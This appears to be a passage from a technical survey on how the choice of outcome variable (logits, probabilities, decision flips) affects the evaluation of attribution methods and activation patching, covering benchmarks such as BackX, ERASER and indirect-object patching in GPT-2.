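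Each method won on its own target, but this was close to inevitable. The nudges followed the sign of the gradient and moved each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. For small steps under such a limit, no other direction raises a quantity faster than the sign of its own gradient. Each gradient therefore has to win on the quantity it was computed from, whether logit or probability, however well it describes the model's reasons. Eriksson and colleagues make a similar criticism, calling the results "very expected".

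A second experiment used larger changes. The researchers blurred parts of bird photographs so that only the regions supporting the top class stayed sharp, or only the regions opposing it. The outcome variable was the top class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. If an explanation is good, keeping the supporting regions should raise this share and keeping the opposing regions should lower it.

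| Images | Share before | Supporting regions kept: logit map | Supporting regions kept: contrastive map | Opposing regions kept: logit map | Opposing regions kept: contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up above 0.1, Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Runner-up above 0.1, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up below 0.1, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.442 | 0.351 |

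All of these figures are for Grad-CAM. The contrastive maps win clearly on images where the model gives two species similar probabilities, the only kind Wang and Wang used. When one species dominates, the advantage disappears for the supporting regions and shrinks for the opposing ones, partly because a share of 0.985 can hardly rise.

This experiment is less circular than the nudging, because blurring half an image is a large change and a gradient doesn't guarantee the effect of a change that large. But the outcome variable was each class's share of the two classes' combined probability, which depends only on the difference between their logits. The outcome was therefore itself a contrast, which gave an advantage to a method that explains contrasts.

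### Planted triggers

Testing whether a method wins because its target matches the outcome variable requires independent knowledge of what the model relies on. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) obtained this knowledge by planting the cause themselves. Their benchmark, BackX, trains a classifier on data in which some images carry an added pattern, the trigger, and a false label. The model learns to give the false label to images that carry the trigger. With a half-transparent trigger, it did so for at least 99.8% of the test images that carried one. On clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary model (92.8% against 94.3%).

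An attribution method then explains why the model gave the false label. The benchmark takes the pixels with the highest scores and replaces them with the same pixels from the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, this repairs the image. Yang and colleagues measured the result in four ways:

- how often the model still gives the false label
- how much of the trigger the selected pixels cover
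- how far the logits of the false and true labels return to their clean values
- how far the two probabilities do so

The last two are fractional changes. If the trigger raises the false label's logit from 2 to 12 and the repair lowers it to 4, 20% of the trigger's effect remains.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, the GTSRB traffic signs and ImageNet, using each method to explain both logits and probabilities. They left out LIME and SHAP, which they consider unreliable and slow. The two class-activation methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad, generally did better when explaining probabilities. The four integration methods, which include integrated gradients, did better when explaining logits. The three methods based on plain gradients gave mixed results for how often the false label remained, but they covered more of the trigger when explaining logits.

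The gap between the two targets narrowed as the number of classes grew, from 10 in CIFAR-10 to 43 in GTSRB and 1,000 in ImageNet. Yang and colleagues put this down to the softmax, which spreads probability over more classes. But there are only three datasets, and they also differ in image size and partly in network, so other causes are possible. The softmax explanation also may not hold for a confident model, which gives its top answer a probability near 1 however many classes there are.

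Yang and colleagues found no pattern of explanations scoring better when the test measured the output they explained. Within each dataset, a method that did better explaining logits than probabilities, or the reverse, did so whether the benchmark measured fractional logit change or fractional probability change. Grad-CAM, for instance, did not switch to doing better with logit explanations when the benchmark measured logits.

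The two scores could have disagreed. Suppose the trigger moves the false label's lead over the true one from −10 to 10, and no other class matters. A repair that brings the lead back to 2 undoes 40% of the change in the lead but only 12% of the change in probability. The null result is therefore informative, and it suggests that each method does better with some outputs than others because of how it computes its explanation. A class-activation map is coarse and covers whatever several classes share, so subtracting the rival classes improves it. An integration method adds up slopes along a path, and most of those slopes are close to zero when the output is a probability.

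This result may not generalise far. Yang and colleagues show the comparison only in plots, so the size of any small shift is unclear. A trigger is also an unusually simple cause. One compact pattern controls the answer almost completely, so a method that finds it will do well on any outcome variable. Ordinary predictions depend on many weaker cues, whose effects on logits and probabilities are more likely to differ.

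The paper's main text says that the integration methods explained logits in the final comparison of all nine methods, but its appendix says they explained probabilities. The paper also reports that Grad-CAM did worse with a contrastive target than with probabilities. This is puzzling if the contrast was Wang and Wang's, because they proved that the two heat maps are identical up to scale.

### Searching for the winning explanation

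Besides explaining the output that a test measures, a method can search for the explanation that scores best on the test. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers don't do this if the metric measures the quality of an explanation. They say an explanation solves a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher.

Their main target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They measure comprehensiveness by removing words one at a time, and sufficiency by adding words one at a time to an empty text. In both cases they start with the most important word and average the probability drop over all the stages.

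Only the order of the words affects this score, so in principle a computer could try every order. Their film reviews average 19 words, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁷ ways. But the score is a sum over stages, and each stage depends only on which words have already been chosen. That makes a beam search possible:

1. Try each word as the most important one and compute its contribution to the score.
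2. Keep the best *B* candidates. *B* is the beam size, which was 100 in the main experiments.
3. Extend each candidate with every word it has not yet used, and again keep the best *B*.
4. Continue until every word has a place, then return the best complete order.

A final step shifts the scores so that words that count against the prediction tend to get negative values. Beam search doesn't guarantee the best order, but it outperformed every established method on a sentiment classifier.

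| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Precision, sentence planted in one class | Precision, sentences planted in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
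| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Occlusion scores each word by how much the output drops when only that word is removed. The beam search took 4.37 seconds per review, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a beam size of 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached a difference of 0.697.

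The obvious objection is that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found that the searched explanations also needed the fewest deletions to flip the decision, although the search had not optimised for that. When they used random noise to shuffle the word order, the searched explanations lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but kept their lead. If these explanations had depended on unusual combinations of words, shuffling should have lowered their scores much more.

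The last two columns of the table come from a harder check. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, so the original text could not predict them, and then inserted sentences that revealed the label, such as "Such a beautiful work." A model trained on these reviews has to rely on the inserted sentences. If a review has k inserted words, precision is the share of the explanation's k top-ranked words that were inserted.

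Beam search was clearly best when only the positive reviews had an inserted sentence, but LIME, occlusion and even the plain gradient beat it when both classes had one. Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to the metric. When only positive reviews have an inserted sentence, deleting it makes the text look like a negative review, so the probability falls sharply and the search finds the sentence. When both classes have one, deleting it leaves a text that looks like neither class, and the search never encounters the change that would reverse the model's prediction. In a third version, which changed common words such as "a" and "the" to match the label, SHAP had the highest precision, although LIME scored much better than SHAP on the metric.

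A win on such a metric therefore shows only that the explanation orders the features in a way that moves the chosen output quickly under the chosen kind of deletion. In some cases the win follows from the definition. For example, occlusion gets a perfect 1.000 on a metric that correlates each word's score with the drop in output caused by deleting it, because occlusion's scores are those drops. On another metric, which checks whether the prediction rises steadily as words are added, a random order beat every method, and Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is flawed.

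The search works with any output, so each outcome variable has its own best-scoring explanation. If Zhou and Shah had averaged logit drops instead of probability drops, a perfect search would have found an explanation that scores at least as well on logits as the one that scores best on probabilities. The two explanations can differ even for a single review and a two-class model, because each score averages over many deletions, and the early deletions may barely change the probability while the model is still certain. We cannot tell from either score which explanation is more faithful.

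Zhou and Shah compare this with ordinary machine learning, where a model has to predict labels it can't see. A deletion metric uses only the input and the model, both of which the explanation method can access. Tests with planted words or triggers do keep something hidden, but they cover only the kinds of reasoning researchers know how to plant. For other cases, Zhou and Shah recommend measuring whether an explanation helps people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation before a model goes into use.

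## How do attribution rankings change between probability drops and changed decisions?

Most benchmarks of attribution methods for text remove words from the input, then measure either how far the probability of the predicted class falls or whether the model's decision changes. The two scores can rank methods differently because of saturation and thresholds. In published comparisons, however, they have agreed more often than these effects might suggest, and the number of words removed has often affected the rankings more than the choice of score.

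### The scores and their formulas

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They also proposed the versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that are now most widely used. If *c* is the class that the model predicts for a text *x*, and *r* is the set of words that an explanation marks as important, then

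comprehensiveness = p_c(x) − p_c(x without r)

sufficiency = p_c(x) − p_c(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Attribution methods score every word, so the tester has to decide how many words count as important. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results.

Three other scores are common. In the table, p_c is the probability of *c* before the removal and q_c is its probability afterwards.

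| Score | How to compute it | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds change | ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)) − ln(q_c / (1 − q_c)) | Higher |
| Top-token flip rate | Share of inputs whose top answer changes when the tester removes the highest-ranked token | Higher |
| Fraction to flip | Smallest number of top-ranked tokens whose removal changes the top answer, divided by the length of the input | Lower |

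With two classes, the log-odds change equals the fall in the logit difference. Some papers use "log-odds" for the drop in log-probability, ln p_c − ln q_c, which can be much smaller when the model is confident. If a probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by 2.3 but the log-probability falls by only 0.009.

The fraction to flip needs a rule for inputs that never flip. The model assigns a class even to an empty text, and an input already in that class may keep its label however much the tester deletes. Serrano and Smith (2019) introduced the score in *Is Attention Interpretable?* and left such inputs out. Later papers give them the worst possible value, 1, so two papers can report different averages from identical deletions.

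### One name for two outcomes

Papers use the terms "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" with different outcome variables. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, cite DeYoung and colleagues for both terms but score them by changed predictions. Their comprehensiveness is the share of removals that change the top answer. Their sufficiency is the share of cases in which the important words alone preserve the top answer. A high sufficiency score is therefore good, whereas a low one is good under DeYoung and colleagues' formula.

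In the film review "A savage, brilliant film", "savage" has a comprehensiveness of 0.091 and "brilliant" 0.306 under DeYoung and colleagues' formula. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, the scores are 0 and 1. Both formulas rank "brilliant" first, but a third word that lowered the probability by 0.02 would rank below "savage" under DeYoung and colleagues' formula and tie with it under Sun and colleagues'.

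The results of the two papers are therefore hard to combine. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, plain gradients and LIME, and LIME scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. Sun and colleagues compared types of explanation and found that scores for single words did best on comprehensiveness, while scores for pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency. Neither result shows what the rankings would have been with the other outcome variable.

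### Which metrics can tell an explanation from noise?

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens with an example in which two metrics rank the same four explanations differently. Each explanation comes from a different method applied to one model's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The methods include word omission, also called occlusion, and a saliency map, which scores each word by its gradient.

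| Method | Rank on sufficiency | Rank on fraction to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

The best and worst methods change places. The outcome variable may not be responsible, though, because sufficiency keeps the important words and fraction to flip deletes them. This is also the only input for which the paper ranks the methods. Its main results rank the metrics, using a property that Chan and colleagues call diagnosticity. For a metric *F* and two explanations *u* and *v* of the same output,

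D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues built pairs in which *u* comes from a real attribution method and *v* gives every word a random score, so *u* is very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if the chance that *v* is more faithful is below a small number ε, the estimate is wrong by less than ε.

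The real explanations came from LIME, word omission, and two versions each of saliency maps and integrated gradients. Chan and colleagues used two models, BERT (a transformer) and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), and three datasets, two of film reviews and one of news articles. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

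| Metric | Outcome variable | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Probability | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Probability | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Probability | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | Probability | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Fraction to flip | Changed decision | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
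| Top-token flip | Changed decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Monotonicity compares the words' scores with the model's probabilities as the tester adds words back, and correlation compares them with the probabilities after the tester deletes each word alone. Chan and colleagues conclude that flip-based metrics are less effective than probability-based ones, and recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On BERT, however, fraction to flip did slightly better than correlation, and the gap between the best and worst probability-based metrics was larger than the gap between fraction to flip and sufficiency, so diagnosticity depends on more than the outcome variable.

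The top-token flip scores 8%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it is a coarse metric. It can only be 0 or 1, so most pairs tie, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure. On the shorter film reviews, its diagnosticity with BERT was 14.8%. Zhou and Shah, who used a similar model on the same dataset, found that deleting a randomly chosen word flips the answer in 3.4% of reviews. If that rate also held for Chan and colleagues' model, the random explanation could have won at most 3.4% of the pairs. The real explanation would then have won at least four-fifths of the pairs that did not tie, so the metric would not favour random explanations. If each tie counted as half a success, the metric would score about 56%, still well below the 75.4% for comprehensiveness.

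Coarseness matters most when a researcher is checking a single explanation, because they will usually learn nothing from whether one deletion flips the answer. Averaging the flips over thousands of inputs can reveal small differences between two methods. Diagnosticity measures success on single pairs, so it penalises coarse metrics more heavily than a comparison averaged over many inputs would.

The test has two other limits. First, it measures whether a metric can separate real methods from noise, which is much easier than ranking good methods correctly. Second, the explanations it treats as faithful mostly explain probabilities. Word omission scores each word by its probability drop, and the gradient methods differentiate the probability. This may favor metrics that also measure probability, although the planted-trigger experiments described earlier found no such pattern.

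### How many words does the tester remove?

The top-token flip counts flips after a single deletion, while comprehensiveness averages probability drops over many deletions, so the two metrics differ in both the outcome they measure and the number of deletions. Zhou and Shah scored the same seven methods on both kinds of flip metric, so their results can be used to separate these two differences. Their version of comprehensiveness deletes words one at a time until none are left.

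| Method | Rank on comprehensiveness | Rank on sufficiency | Fraction to flip | Top-token flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1 | 1 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 3 | 3 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 5 | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Plain gradient | 6 | 6 | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Random order | 7 | 7 | 72.3% | 3.4% |

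Comprehensiveness and fraction to flip put all seven methods in the same order. Both delete words starting with the highest-ranked, so this is a fairly clean comparison of outcome variables.

The top-token flip rate gives a different order, with occlusion rising from fifth to first. It uses the same outcome variable as fraction to flip, so the cause must be the number of words removed. The probability drop after one deletion would also put occlusion first, because occlusion ranks words by exactly that drop. The winners are therefore:

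| Words removed | Winner on probability drop | Winner on changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The top word only | Occlusion | Occlusion |
| One after another until none are left | Beam search | Beam search |

Occlusion does badly on long sequences of deletions because it tests each word while all the others are present, so words that make the same point may all get low scores.

Zhou and Shah state as a theorem that no method can beat occlusion on the top-token flip. This is true for a two-class model such as theirs, because if deleting at least one word would push the probability below one half, so would deleting the word that causes the largest drop. Occlusion's 26.4% is therefore the share of reviews in which at least one single-word deletion flips the answer. LIME reaches 25.5%, so its score on this metric is almost indistinguishable from a perfect one. The theorem fails with three classes.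 Suppose the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Deleting one word changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and deleting another changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Occlusion ranks the first word higher, but only deleting the second flips the answer.

When the model is confident, comprehensiveness and fraction to flip agree because the model's probability stays near 1 for the first few deletions, then falls steeply and stays near 0. Comprehensiveness, the average probability drop, is therefore roughly the share of deletions that come after the flip, or 1 minus the fraction to flip. This approximation gives 0.748 for beam search, against a measured 0.740, and 0.719 for LIME, against a measured 0.682. It is less accurate for the plain gradient (0.455 against 0.327), possibly because a bad ordering often deletes a word that flips the answer and then another that flips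 it back. Flipping back lowers comprehensiveness but doesn't affect fraction to flip, which depends only on when the first flip happens.

This result comes from one model on one dataset of short reviews with two classes. The approximation would be less accurate for a less confident model or a task with many classes, so the two rankings could differ.

### The attention debate

The same two outcome variables appear in a dispute about attention weights. An attention layer gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and uses these weights to average the model's internal representations of the words. Researchers often displayed the weights as heat maps and treated them as explanations.

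Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, mainly using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They measured changes in the output by total variation distance, which with two classes is the size of the change in probability. They first ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the output, then compared this ranking with the attention weights using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged about 0.3 on long film reviews and 0.05 to 0.14 on newsgroup posts.

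Using a logit difference instead of the probability would have changed these correlations little, because on a single two-class input it can change the order of two words only if one lowers the probability and the other raises it.

The choice of outcome matters more in Jain and Wallace's other experiments, which altered the attention weights and checked whether the prediction changed. For one negative review, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006, and a set of weights chosen to differ from the originals left the probability at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that if very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights can't explain it.

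But 0.01 is close to zero. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 changes the log-odds by about 0.5, and a fall from 0.010 to 0.004 changes them by about 0.9. From a starting probability of one half, a change of 0.006 would change the log-odds by only 0.02. So shuffling the weights had an effect on this review that is barely visible on the probability scale, and a count of flips would have missed it completely. This makes the shuffling result less striking, but it doesn't show that attention is a good explanation, since the search for alternative weights can succeed on any scale.

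Serrano and Smith measured two outcomes of the same interventions on models that sorted texts into five or ten classes. They set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and recorded both decision flips and Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Removing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one on both outcomes, with a similar share of exceptions. Flips were much less informative about individual texts, because neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of them.

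Serrano and Smith then removed weights from the top of the ranking downwards until the decision flipped, and compared attention with a ranking based on gradients. In every model whose earlier layers mixed information between words, removing weights in gradient order flipped the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in attention order. In models without such layers, attention did as well as gradients or better. Their verdict on attention thus became less favourable after they removed more weights and compared attention with a stronger alternative, although the outcome variable stayed the same. They also warn that flips would be too coarse for language modelling or translation, where so many outputs are possible that almost any change might alter the top answer.

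Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) kept Jain and Wallace's outcome variable but objected to the intervention. The part of the model that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest, so replacing the weights separately for each text produces behavior that no trained model would show. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

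They also tested whether the weights were useful to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On the long film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original model's weights. With the imitator's weights it scored 0.700, below the 0.863 it reached with equal weights for all words. On records of patients with anaemia, however, the scores with the two sets of weights were nearly the same (0.931 and 0.932). Two sets of weights can therefore be equivalent when the outcome is the original model's prediction but very different when the outcome is another model's accuracy.

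*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) re-examines the alternative weights by comparing only their "effective" part with that of the original weights. The effective part is a projection meant to isolate what can influence the output. Where the two sets of weights gave nearly the same prediction, their effective parts were also close. Much of the apparent difference between the two explanations was therefore in components of the weights that had little effect on the prediction, so the dispute is again more about interventions than outcome variables.

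### Images and graphs

DeYoung and colleagues average over several removals, an idea they took from tests of image classifiers. In a deletion test, the tester removes pixels in order of importance and plots the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back. The plot can show either the probability of the predicted class or the model's accuracy over all the images.

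These curves are the text metrics in another form. The area under a deletion curve of probabilities is the original probability minus the average drop, so it ranks methods the same way comprehensiveness does. If every image starts out correctly classified and flips once, the area under the accuracy curve is the average fraction to flip. For example, an image that the model classifies correctly until 30% of its pixels are gone, and incorrectly from then on, contributes a value of 0.3 to that average.

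Some accuracy-based tests also change the model. In ROAR, which DeYoung and colleagues mention as similar to their own score, the researcher retrains the network after removing each fraction of the pixels. Retraining avoids testing the network on damaged images unlike any it has seen, but the retrained network may learn to use features that the original ignored. If ROAR and an ordinary deletion test rank two methods differently, the retraining is as likely to be the cause as the outcome variable.

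Graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules, have a score called fidelity that exists in both versions. An explanation picks out part of the graph, and the tester removes that part. If *y* is the label of the graph *G* and *G′* is what remains, then for a single graph

probability fidelity = p_y(G) − p_y(G′)

accuracy fidelity = 1[prediction for G is y] − 1[prediction for G′ is y]

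where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Testers average both over many graphs. A companion pair of scores keeps the selected part and removes the rest, as sufficiency does for text.

The meaning of *y* can matter as much as the choice between the two formulas. If *y* is the model's own prediction, accuracy fidelity is a flip rate. If *y* is the true label, a correct explanation can get a negative score. Suppose a network wrongly labels a harmless molecule as toxic because of one ring of atoms, and an explanation correctly identifies that ring. Removing the ring changes the prediction to "harmless", so accuracy fidelity is 0 − 1 = −1. Probability fidelity is also negative, because the probability of the true label has risen. A faithfulness test should therefore use the model's prediction as *y*, since the explanation is meant to account for what the model did,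 including its mistakes.

### Next-token predictions and a recent benchmark

When a language model predicts the next token, a drop in the probability of one token and a change of top token are both narrow outcomes. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, added two that cover the ten likeliest tokens. They kept the most important words of a sentence, masked the others and measured:

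- the drop in the probability of the original top token
- the combined change in the probabilities of the original ten likeliest tokens, which they call probability divergence
- the share of those ten tokens that are still among the ten likeliest

The second of these adds up signed changes, so a gain of 0.2 for one of the ten tokens cancels a loss of 0.2 for another. This means it isn't a divergence in the usual sense. The third extends the idea of a flip to ten answers but ignores their order.

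Amara and colleagues tested seven methods, including two versions of their own method, which uses the grammatical structure of the sentence. Their main conclusions did not depend on the outcome variable. Both versions beat LIME and a random baseline on each measure, for both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Most of these comparisons appear only in plots, so the ranking may still have changed slightly between measures.

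Changing the model had a much larger effect. SampleShapley, which approximates Shapley values by sampling, had the second-best probability divergence on all three datasets with GPT-2. With Mistral 7B it came last on all three, behind the random baseline. On one set of general factual statements, where lower scores are better, SampleShapley scored 0.283 with GPT-2 and the random baseline scored 0.572. With Mistral 7B, SampleShapley scored 0.786 and the baseline scored 0.711.

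*CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) scores features using the model's decisions, but evaluates those scores by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both computed from probabilities. To score a feature, it generates 50 altered inputs that change the decision and 50 that do not, then measures how differently the feature is distributed in the two groups. On a diabetes dataset, CID's mean comprehensiveness was 0.54, compared with 0.13 for both SHAP and LIME.

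This apparent win for a decision-based method on a test of probabilities is doubtful. The model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, and the test removed a feature by setting it to its mean. Removing features in order of their signed contribution to the sum therefore gives the largest possible probability drop at every step. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP values for the log-odds are exactly these contributions, so no method should beat SHAP. SHAP may have lost because the comparison ranked its features by size and ignored their sign. On a second dataset, about heart disease, all four methods had a comprehensiveness above 1, which is impossible for an average of probability drops.

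### Comparing explanations across models

Comparing models raises a further problem, which affects both outcome variables. *Normalized AOPC* illustrates it with two linear models that take the same four features, all equal to 1. The first model gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1.0. Since the models are linear, the weights are perfectly faithful explanations.

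Deleting the features in order of importance lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75, and the second model's by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model's explanation appears more faithful only because that model relies on fewer features. The score also depends on how the features combine. The best possible score is 0.60 for a model that needs only one feature from each of two pairs, and 0.925 for a model that needs both features in each pair.

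The rescaling mentioned earlier uses the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could reach:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then get a perfect 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, so for longer texts the paper approximates them with Zhou and Shah's beam search, run once for the highest score and once for the lowest. On short restaurant reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

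The paper uses Kendall's tau to compare rankings based on the original scores with rankings based on the rescaled scores. For comprehensiveness, tau ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 across five datasets for rankings of models, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods. A tau of 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models change order. Sufficiency showed the same pattern on four datasets, but on the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the order of the models did not change and the order of the methods changed slightly. The paper found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores across models, and suggests that their conclusions may need to be checked.

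Switching to decision flips would not solve the problem, as the paper suggests and the two linear models show. Suppose the decision changes when the output falls below 0.5. The first model's decision flips after two deletions and the second's after one, so the fraction to flip is 50% for the first and 25% for the second, although both explanations are perfect.

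## How does the outcome variable change which parts of a language model seem to matter?

Attribution methods score parts of the input. To find which parts of a language model produce an answer, researchers usually use activation patching, mostly on attention heads and MLP layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Attention heads and MLP layers both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

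### Three runs of one model

A patching experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run.

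If the model now answers "Paris", the patched component carried information that the answer depends on. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and maps the effects.

Let LD be the logit of the clean answer ("Paris") minus the logit of the corrupted answer ("Rome"). The usual score is

normalised effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. When the outcome variable is probability, Zhang and Nanda use the unnormalized increase in the probability of "Paris" from the corrupted run to the patched run. For KL divergence, they measure how much closer the patch brings the whole output distribution to the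 clean one.

On a single pair of prompts, the division can't change how the components rank, because they all share a denominator. But it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops such pairs, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one test on Qwen2.5-7B.

There are two common ways to corrupt a prompt. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, as in the example above. The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent those words. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement because noise may put the model into states that did not occur in training.

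Patching can also go in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can identify different components. Suppose the model needs both A and B to produce the answer. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, but damaging either one in the clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, while damaging one has no effect. No outcome variable can detect a component whose patch leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of patching limits which components can be found with any outcome variable.

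### Where does GPT-2 XL recall a fact?

Zhang and Nanda believe theirs was the first systematic study of these choices. In one test, they examined a claim by Meng and colleagues that language models recall facts in their middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

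| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token has the largest effect on both outcome variables, by a wide margin on probability and a small one on logit difference. With noise, the last subject token has a larger effect than the middle tokens on probability, but a smaller one on logit difference. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency when they patched more or fewer layers at once, and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

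The shape of the softmax could produce a gap of this kind. The average logit difference on the clean prompts was 6.85. Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so the corrupted average was −6.85. Suppose one patch restores 60% of the distance between these averages and another restores 30%, and that the softmax covers only the two answers. The first patch raises the logit difference to 1.37 and the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.80. The second raises them to −2.74 and 0.06. The first patch has twice the effect of the second in logits but about 13 times the effect in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, for this reason, probability makes patching maps too sharp.

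The same curve makes it harder to interpret the effect of patching several layers together. Using noise as the corruption method and probability as the outcome variable, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of a joint patch was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, and they suggest that the layers may cooperate. But suppose five layers each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −5, with no interaction between them. Patching one layer raises the probability by 0.011, so the five separate effects sum to 0.056, but patching all five together raises it by 0.493. Some of the apparent cooperation may therefore come from the probability scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because joint patches typically had peaks at least 20% higher across the outcome variables and corruption methods.

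The corruption method mattered at least as much as the outcome variable in these experiments. Whichever outcome variable Zhang and Nanda used, the middle-layer peak at the last subject token was much weaker with token replacement than with noise. The peak was two to five times as high with noise.

### A head that lowers the right answer

Much of the work on patching uses the indirect-object task. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to avoid it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both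 counted from zero.)

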